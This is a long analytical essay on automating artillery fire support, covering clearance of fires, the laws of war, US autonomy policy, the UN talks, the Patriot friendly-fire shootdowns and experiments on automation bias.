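Even a seemingly simple control like a forbidden area can fail. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The announcement alone doesn't establish what went wrong, but a protected building next to a military one leaves little room for error. A list of forbidden areas protects such a building only if someone has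 added the building to it with the correct outline and the weapon lands where its users intended.

Identifying a target with vehicle-recognition software takes more than a comparison of data, because the software gives a probability, and what that probability means depends on what else is on the road. Suppose a program flags 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. If 10 military and 90 civilian vehicles drive past, it flags on average 9.5 of the military ones and 4.5 of the civilian ones, so about a third of the vehicles it flags are civilian. On a road with only military traffic, none would be, even though the program is equally accurate. Somebody therefore has to know what traffic the road carries and how sure to be before firing.

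According to Hoffman, the US Army has tested software that drafts a request for fire, which a soldier then accepts or rejects.

### The patrol that moved

A computer can correctly compare the displayed distance between friendly troops and a target with the minimum allowed, and still pass a dangerous mission. Suppose, using invented figures, that a battery wants to fire at a vehicle and no friendly troops may be within 600 metres of it. The display shows the nearest patrol 1,500 metres from the target, so the software passes the mission with 900 metres to spare.

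But the patrol last reported its position twenty minutes ago and has been walking ever since. At 4 kilometres an hour it covers about 67 metres a minute, so it may have gone 1,330 metres. If it walked towards the point where the guns are aiming, it is now about 170 metres away and would have covered the 900 metres to spare in thirteen and a half minutes. A vehicle driving at 30 kilometres an hour would have covered them in less than two.

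The software correctly calculated whether the patrol was far enough away based on its reported position, but the commander needed to know whether that was true of its actual position.

Designers could allow for movement by surrounding each unit with a forbidden circle that grows as its last report gets older. After twenty minutes, the circle around this patrol would have a radius of 600 + 1,330 = 1,930 metres and cover about ten times as much ground as it did at the start. One silent radio would block fire over nearly 12 square kilometres, possibly including fire that the patrol badly needs. If the enemy jammed many radios at once, the circles would cover much of the map, and the staff would soon look for a way to turn them off. The software would also put no circle around a unit that nobody had entered into the system.

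The older remedy is to call the patrol's headquarters and ask. This helps only if whoever answers knows something that isn't on the display. Suppose the display misses a friendly unit near the target in one dangerous mission out of 100, and a radio call does too. If the two fail independently, both miss the unit in only one in 10,000. If the officer who answers reads the position off a copy of the same display, the two fail together, so the call delays the mission and the rate stays at about one in 100.

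The American joint manual on fire support warns against relying on any single safeguard to clear fires, and two copies of one display are in effect a single safeguard. According to Hoffman, the manual recommends leaving decisions to engage with "well-trained and qualified personnel". An officer who clears a mission alone is also a single safeguard, so the warning applies to people as much as to software.

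### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Besides checking for friendly troops and aircraft, an army must follow international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight and protects civilians. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), an explainer from a Turkish news channel, lists three duties: attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them. The treaty that sets out these duties most fully is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the core of these duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

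Distinction means aiming only at combatants and military objectives. Under the protocol, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. An artillery officer therefore can't conclude that the people beside a truck are probably soldiers just because nobody has shown that they aren't.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected concrete military advantage. Whether an attack complies depends on what the attacker knew, or should have found out, at the time, not on whether civilians actually died.

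This comparison is the hardest part of clearance to automate. Software can estimate how far fragments fly and how many people usually live in a block of flats, but there is no accepted rate for weighing injuries and deaths against a military gain, such as denying an enemy battalion a bridge it needs before dark. A programmer who built such a rate into the software would be making the moral judgement in advance, for streets and battles they had never seen.

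The third duty, precaution, requires the people planning an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. For artillery, precaution may mean waiting until a street empties or using a more accurate shell. The duty to cancel makes a dead radio link a legal problem as well as a technical one, because the commander can't order the launcher to stop.

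### One soldier with several duties

The protocol places the duty of precaution on those who plan or decide on an attack. In a traditional fire mission, they are mainly the commander who approves it and the staff who advise on it. Members of a gun crew must refuse an obviously criminal order, but they can rarely recognise one from a direction, an elevation and a fuze setting.

A soldier who does the work of several, as Hoffman's Ukrainian navigator did, takes on the duties of each part of that work. Whoever identifies the target has to take care to identify it correctly, and whoever approves the attack has to weigh the harm, even under a heavy workload.

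Commanders can delegate authority to engage to a subordinate, but Hoffman writes that the legal obligations of targeting "stay at their level either way". A commander who delegates is therefore also responsible for the choice of subordinate and the conditions in which that person has to work.

The law requires only feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the time and information available. A lone soldier might truthfully say that there was no time for another check. But if a commander gives that soldier five checks to make, half a minute to make them and an old map, the commander has partly caused the lack of time. An army presumably cannot escape a legal precaution by abolishing the post of the officer who used to take it. It is much less certain how a court would divide the blame between the soldier and the commander.

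Software can't bear these duties, so they stay with people even when a program did most of the work. A soldier who approves a machine's suggestion is legally in much the same position as one who approves a colleague's. In practice, though, the machine's suggestion may be harder to question, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### Legal review before a weapon enters service

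Targeting law applies to each attack, while a separate duty applies to the weapon before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews the legality of its weapons as a matter of policy.

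An ordinary howitzer easily passes a legal weapons review because a crew can aim it at a military target and expect to hit near it. But a mission fired with an approved gun can still be unlawful, for example if somebody mistakes a bakery for a depot.

Software makes the review harder because an update can change what a recognition program treats as a target, whereas a barrel changes little apart from wear. Reviewers have to decide how large a change must be before the weapon counts as new, and whether a program that only marks vehicles on a map is part of a weapon.

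In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, the Pentagon asks lawyers to finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will avoid extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The Pentagon also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, which is reasonable for a unit under attack by drones. The memorandum covers only counter-drone systems. If the Pentagon extended the approach to artillery, the review of target-recognition software would depend largely on whether the people classifying it considered it a sensor or a weapon.

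### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on automation in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each shot.

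The sentence comes from the first version of the directive, issued in 2012. The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the Pentagon did not change it in the revision and that it has been central to the American position at the United Nations. Critics object that nobody has defined "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint.

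A fixed definition would be difficult to write, however. A ship's defences may have a few seconds to stop a missile over open sea, while an artillery officer may have several minutes to consider a target beside a village. Any rule strict enough to protect the village might leave the ship too little time to defend itself. But outsiders can hardly ever show that somebody has broken a flexible standard.

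More exact parts of the directive require testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or prompt the operator for more input. A launcher whose approval expires after a set time would fit that rule well. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

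The Pentagon generally requires three senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, so a software update can trigger one. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. Some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they select only objects, not people, as targets.

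Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. It sets out an approval procedure that any weapon may pass.

Most of today's automated artillery would not need the senior review. The RCH 155 and the XM1776 load and point themselves, but people choose their targets. The directive also excludes unguided munitions, such as ordinary artillery shells, but covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

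A drone, a recognition program, planning software and an automatic howitzer could together find a target and hit it with a plain shell, although none of them does the whole job alone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating such a chain as a single weapon system and changing the definition to match. This suits artillery better than a definition written for a single machine, because artillery has always divided its work among many people and devices.

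### American policy in 2026

The directive's January 2023 text may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and required it to review the directive every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

The American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish, says that humans currently initiate actions but anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it also warns that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

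A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future, because the official was describing current practice.

That future may reach the artillery soon. Army guidance of 1 October 2026 calls for faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The phrase does not specify which task is autonomous, so it could just mean launchers that drive themselves, as DeepFires does.

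Written principles also depend on people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials from 10 Pentagon AI projects how far they followed the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines. Three didn't know whether anybody would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, so they could hardly promise that somebody would notice if it started to go wrong. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The sample was small, at 10 of more than 300 projects, and some of those were at an early stage.

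### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon in much the same way as Lundgren and Wood. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* contrasts such a weapon with a remotely piloted drone and with software that only recommends an attack. It also describes a borderline case from July 2026, when a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation, human operators directed the drone to attack the station, and its software then chose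 the specific target there, probably some propane tanks.

In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on basic elements for defining these weapons. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday the 21st. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, said Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already caused some formal sessions to be cancelled.

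*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the conference reached a compromise giving the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution, passed in October, in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. That is more than the roughly 100 states that want a binding instrument, because a government can favour an instrument without wanting it to be binding.

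Governments that object to the consensus rule could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The 2008 treaty outlawed many types of artillery shell and rocket for the countries that joined. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty.

### Who should approve

One argument for letting a qualified soldier approve fire is that the soldier watching the drone's picture sees the target in real time, while an officer further back hears about it later and in less detail. If a child walks into the frame, the soldier is the first to know and can stop the mission without asking anyone. Slow approval can also lead to deaths, because an enemy gun that escapes will fire again. Hoffman points out that soldiers at a low level already have such authority. A certified terminal attack controller may release an aircraft's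 weapons, but a soldier without the certificate may not, even if that soldier can see the target. In his view, the safeguard is the qualification standard and has little to do with rank.

A separate officer can judge a target more independently than a soldier who has spent an hour hunting for a gun and wants to have found one. The officer can more easily ask what else the object might be, and may know about a patrol or a hospital that is not visible on the screen. Proportionality is another reason to involve a separate officer, because it requires comparing the possible harm with the value of the target. The soldier at the screen may have the best view of the harm, but the target's value depends on a wider plan that the soldier may never have seen. The commander or a staff officer is more often able to weigh both.

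The officer's check is not independent if the officer sees only the observer's summary and the same digital map. It then still delays the mission but adds little protection. Approval times also vary too much between missions for one approval rule to suit them all.

A commander could vary the arrangement by target, depending on how much judgement the mission needs. The qualified soldier could approve fire on enemy vehicles in open country, within a marked area and for a limited time, while a separate officer would still have to approve fire on anything near houses or near troops whose positions are uncertain. The weakness is that the soldier at the screen would often decide which kind of mission it is, for example by judging that a building is empty.

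Both arrangements keep a person in charge of approval. The ICRC's proposal covers weapons that operate without this person. According to Anews, the ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and that restricts the rest. The legal argument for this is strong, because the user of such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when, and so can't properly weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. The treaty would ban an automatic chain that shelled soldiers on sight and restrict one that shelled only tanks. It would not affect a howitzer that only loads itself.

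There is also a practical argument for a treaty rather than national policy. A president can order a directive rewritten in 90 days, and the Pentagon can revise its doctrine without telling the public. An army that expects its enemies to remove their safeguards has a reason to remove its own, as the new American doctrine suggests. A shared, binding limit is one of the few things that could weaken that reason.

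Opponents of a ban can argue that existing law already applies to these weapons, and that a ban without the main military powers would bind mostly countries that don't have them. Verification is a more serious problem. An inspector can count missiles or look for mines, but a software change could allow a launcher that required a soldier's approval to fire without it. Inspectors would need records of who approved each attack, and few armies will want to share those during a war.

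## How people fail when they supervise automated weapons

The rules on approval assume that a person who reviews a machine's work will notice its mistakes. Psychologists had reasons to doubt this long before software could draft a request for fire. In the closest well-documented military case, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days in 2003.

### Bainbridge's argument

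*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Plant engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, who had to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who once ran the plant well by hand may be a beginner again after a long time watching it. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when they need more skill than average. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and Bainbridge thought people acquired this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. She worried that early automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would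 never learn it.

The operator also needs to know what is happening when they take over. Some operators who ran industrial plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have time to do this.

Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and lack of sleep can only make that worse. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Bainbridge was also sceptical about making operators keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

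Bainbridge's last point is that a person who supervises a computer has "an impossible task". Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the supervisor can't check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. It is hard to see why human judgement should be good enough to review a decision it wasn't good enough to make.

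Human review is more useful for some artillery tasks than for others. Nobody can redo a ballistic calculation in their head, but an officer clearing a mission may know that a patrol has moved.

A fire direction operator is in much the position Bainbridge described. The software's firing data are nearly always right, so the operator's remaining job is to notice the rare wrong input, which may have been the problem at Fort Drum in 2002, and to work by hand if the computer fails. Operators who learned on charts can do both for a while. An army that automates therefore gets the benefits immediately, but some of the drawbacks appear only when those operators retire.

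A section chief who supervises several launchers has little to do while they drive themselves, until one gets stuck or loses its link. The chief then has to work out where it is, what it was doing and whether it is loaded, while the other launchers carry on.

Suppose each of four launchers needs the chief's full attention 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two or more will need it at once about 5 percent of the time. If each needs attention 20 percent of the time, that rises to 18 percent, so doubling the demand more than triples the overlaps. In combat the demands wouldn't be independent, because jamming or enemy shelling would affect several launchers at once.

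### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air and its computer classifies them. An operator has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history of Patriot by an Army psychologist who worked on the system, on and off, for more than 35 years. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more friendly aircraft to confuse with the enemy. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

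That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of the engagement. Hawley wrote a 1992 paper summarising research on people and automation, and argued for caution. He says his argument had no effect. The Army went on to use less experienced crews and train them less.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, describes what happened next.

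A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent out an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in what it took to be self-defence, killing both men in what was actually a friendly Tornado aircraft.

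The battery crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they couldn't see the wider airspace picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes that could have identified the Tornado. The aircraft's equipment for the other mode had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the aircrew didn't know.

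American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry listed the IFF fault as one of eight contributory factors. Another was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which covered types found worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have. A third was the Army's training, which had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

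The two findings are compatible because the crew followed bad rules. This makes the Tornado an odd example of automation bias, which sounds like a flaw in the operator, because the Army had taught the crew that flaw.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

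The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the official inquiry into a Patriot launch on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for a missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were tracking one real missile. The centre then ordered a launch that killed Lieutenant Nathan White.

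Hawley instead says that the officer in charge at the command centre ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Hawley also says that the original track was false, a product of electromagnetic interference, and that the Patriot missile detected the F/A-18 while searching for a target that didn't exist.

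The two accounts may describe the same order, which the inquiry read as an order to launch. If Hawley is right, nobody consciously decided to fire. The second check failed in both accounts. Three groups had checked the track, but each treated the others' reports as confirmation, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight, which he thought unfair. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

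### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the computer had misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real attacks. A crew that trusts every classification will therefore do well in a heavy missile attack but badly when most of the objects in the sky are friendly aircraft.

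The Board recommended giving operators more control, but that makes sense only if they have the skill to use it, and in 2003 many didn't. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied". Slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) add that simulators didn't train operators to deal with false targets. Bainbridge had predicted that automation would erode operators' skills, but the Army's choice of training caused part of the loss.

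On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and the jet's two crew members ejected, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Citing the investigation, Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the sailors on watch did not clearly know which of their identification functions were working.

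People also mistakenly shoot down friendly aircraft without misleading information from a missile battery's computer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* describes a suspected case involving a piloted fighter. Patriot's record therefore shows how supervision fails, but not that people would have made fewer mistakes on their own.

### How artillery differs

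An artillery officer usually has more than a minute to decide whether to fire. Waiting may let a target escape, but officers seldom expect it to get them killed, as the Patriot crew did. Artillery software also mostly calculates how to hit a target that somebody else has chosen, whereas Patriot's computer classified the target.

Artillery is harder to supervise for other reasons. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that, if it works, answers an electronic query, but a farmer's truck has no such equipment. Operators also can't abort an ordinary shell in flight, as they can a Patriot missile.

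Counter-battery fire most resembles the Patriot case. An officer receives a radar report of an enemy gun and is under pressure to shoot at a symbol on a screen before the gun fires again or drives off. Routine missions resemble it less, because their reviewers are more likely to grow careless after a long series of correct answers than to panic after hours of boredom.

### Experiments on automation bias

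Researchers divide automation bias into errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where they follow the machine's wrong advice. The rest of this section is mostly about errors of commission, like the one that destroyed the Tornado.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, final version 2024). Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had finished testing and training.

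People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who knew a little more and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

I would be careful with these figures, because changing an answer isn't automation bias if the advice is right. The participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, without time pressure, and guessing would have given 2.5.

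*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets took the same test in May 2025. According to the paper's summary tables, the cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of the rounds with advice and the survey group in 23 percent. The paper's text gives lower rates, 6.5 and 11.6 percent, but in both versions the cadets switched a little over half as often as the survey group.

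The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the source was. According to the rates in the text, they switched 8.5 percent of the time when the source had finished its testing and 4.6 percent when it hadn't. It made little difference to them whether the source was a human or an AI. The public hardly reacted to the information about testing.

The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of those rounds. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to bias and suggest their education may be the reason.

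The cadets' training in AI may have helped, but they were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right against 52 percent for the public. People who can recognise the aircraft need less advice, whatever they have been taught about AI. Another difference is that the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, though the researchers argue that the comparison is still valid.

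Both experiments probably understate the risk in artillery. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which made them think about the aircraft first. A soldier using Project Shrike's accept-or-reject screen sees the machine's answer immediately. The advice in the experiments was also often wrong, which kept people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

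Operators can also cause deaths by trusting an automated system too little. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, and the crew overruled the system.

### More missions and a tired reviewer

Another invented example shows how software can cause more harm even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose it prepares 1,000 missions and 1 percent of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 percent of the 10 errors, so 4 get through. The army then doubles the number of missions without adding reviewers. With half as much time for each mission, the reviewer catches only 40 percent of the 20 errors, so 12 get through.

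| Missions | Wrong | Reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 80% | 4 |

The number of missions has doubled, but three times as many errors get through. To keep the number of missed errors at 4, the reviewer would have to catch 80 percent of the errors while working twice as fast, or the software's error rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about a third of 1 percent.

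The reviewer will also object to some correct missions. If the reviewer objects to 2 percent of the 1,980 correct ones, there will be about 40 mistaken objections and 8 errors caught, so five out of six objections will be wrong. After a few weeks of this, a reviewer could reasonably decide that the machine is usually right, and the catch rate would fall again.

### What might help

The Army has partly tried training crews with deliberate faults. After 2003 it added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reports that the same sort of error still occurred in later tests of new software, especially when something unexpected happened. He doesn't think the training went far enough, so the Army's poor results are only weak evidence against the idea itself.

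Bainbridge would plant faults only in the simulator. If an army planted them in a system used for real missions, crews might stop trusting it, or do all the work themselves while still having to check the machine. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so crews need both a list of known failures and practice in working out what has gone wrong.

Displays that show uncertainty have some experimental support. The cadets gave less weight to a source when they learned that it was still in testing. But that information described the source as a whole, and the researchers had made the advice equally likely to be wrong either way. The experiment shows that cadets notice such information, but it can't show that a percentage beside each target would help them catch more errors.

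Explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. A simpler improvement would be to show when part of the system isn't working, which the sailors on the Gettysburg needed to know. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" for much the same reason.

In the F/A-18 case, the people making second checks had heard one another's conclusions, which made the checks less independent. A better check would have the second person identify the target from the original picture before seeing anyone else's answer. According to Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the output and verify it independently. In the invented example, a second reviewer who independently caught 40 percent of the remaining 12 errors would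 leave about 7, which is still more than the original 4, and the check would require another person.

Neither aircraft experiment tested how many systems one person can supervise, since participants dealt with one piece of advice at a time. To test the Army's plan for up to four DeepFires launchers per command vehicle, trainers could add launchers one by one, plant the same faults each time and see when the crew starts to miss them. The limit would probably depend on what the launchers were doing, so a crew that can handle four on a quiet road might manage only two during a fire mission.

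Manual practice is the remedy that follows most directly from Bainbridge's argument. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. A fire direction team could work out one practice mission by hand each shift and compare the result with the computer's. Bainbridge argued for this without testing it, but it would be easy to try.

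An hour of practice each week also won't do much for operators who are about to leave. Hawley complains that the Army still moves Patriot operators to other jobs before they become really good at this one.

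## Does automation make fire support faster?

Armies accept the risks of supervising fast machines because they expect faster fire to protect their own troops and hit more of the enemy. Machines have clearly shortened some stages of a fire mission. How much faster the whole mission becomes depends on which stage caused most of the delay, and this is often not the work done at the gun.

### The case for tempo

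People argue for faster fire because targets move and because the enemy quickly finds a gun that has fired. Bill Koziar, a retired American artillery officer, wrote in a March 2026 opinion piece for Defense News that a Russian radar can locate a howitzer within seconds of its first round. The crew of a towed M777 can need seven and a half minutes to leave, which he calls "a death sentence". The US Army defends its uncrewed launchers in similar terms in *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence*, published on DVIDS, where it lists drones, satellites and radar as reasons a stationary gun or convoy is easy to hit. Hoffman applies the argument to targets in his Modern War Institute article. He writes that in Ukraine a request sent along the traditional chain would arrive too late because "the minutes were gone".

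On this view, each second saved makes it more likely that the target will still be there when the shells land and that the crew will be gone when the enemy fires back.

A hypothetical example shows the rough size of the first benefit. Suppose half the vehicles that halt in view leave within five minutes, and half of the rest leave in the next five. Then 41 percent of targets would still be in place for a mission that takes 390 seconds, and 47 percent for one that takes 325 seconds. Each second saved adds about a tenth of a percentage point, which is trivial in one mission but adds up over thousands.

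### Adding up the stages

If each stage waits for the one before it, the total time is the sum of the stages. A mission might need 300 seconds for clearance, 30 for calculation and 60 for aiming, or 390 in total. If new software cuts calculation to 5 seconds and new motors cut aiming to 20, those stages become six and three times as fast, but the mission still takes 325 seconds, a saving of only 17 percent. Even if calculation and aiming were instant, the mission would take 300 seconds. Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

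| Invented mission | Clearance | Calculation | Aiming | Total | Targets still in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 s | 30 s | 60 s | 390 s | 41% |
| Faster calculation and aiming | 300 s | 5 s | 20 s | 325 s | 47% |
| Clearance halved, nothing else changed | 150 s | 30 s | 60 s | 240 s | 57% |
| Clearance in 10 seconds, nothing else changed | 10 s | 30 s | 60 s | 100 s | 79% |
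| All three stages faster | 10 s | 5 s | 20 s | 35 s | 92% |

If clearance takes only 10 seconds, the same faster gun cuts the total time by 65 percent instead of 17. A faster gun therefore helps most when an army has already sped up clearance.

Stages can also overlap. A crew can point the gun while the staff are still checking the mission, and hold fire until somebody approves it. If calculation and aiming fit inside the 300 seconds of clearance, the old equipment finishes in 300 seconds, which is faster than the new equipment used one stage at a time. The new equipment then saves no time until clearance gets shorter. Rearranging the work sometimes helps more than buying new equipment. Hoffman's two Ukrainians, who finished in ninety seconds with a cracked tablet, had mainly rearranged the work.

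The example leaves out finding the target, the shell's flight and any correcting shots. A gun that loads itself doesn't speed up the first two. The example also assumes that the guns are in position, which towed guns often aren't. In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the transcript of a November press briefing, an artillery battalion commander says that a platoon of three takes about ten minutes or less to get ready. For a unit that has just stopped, this can easily be the slowest stage, and a self-propelled automatic gun can shorten it considerably.

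### Counting rounds and soldiers

Koziar's article includes a comparison by KNDS, which makes the RCH 155. In it, a force of RCH 155s fires the same 216 rounds as twice as many M109s, the US Army's current self-propelled howitzer.

| | M109 | RCH 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 24 | 12 |
| Soldiers | 144 | 24 |
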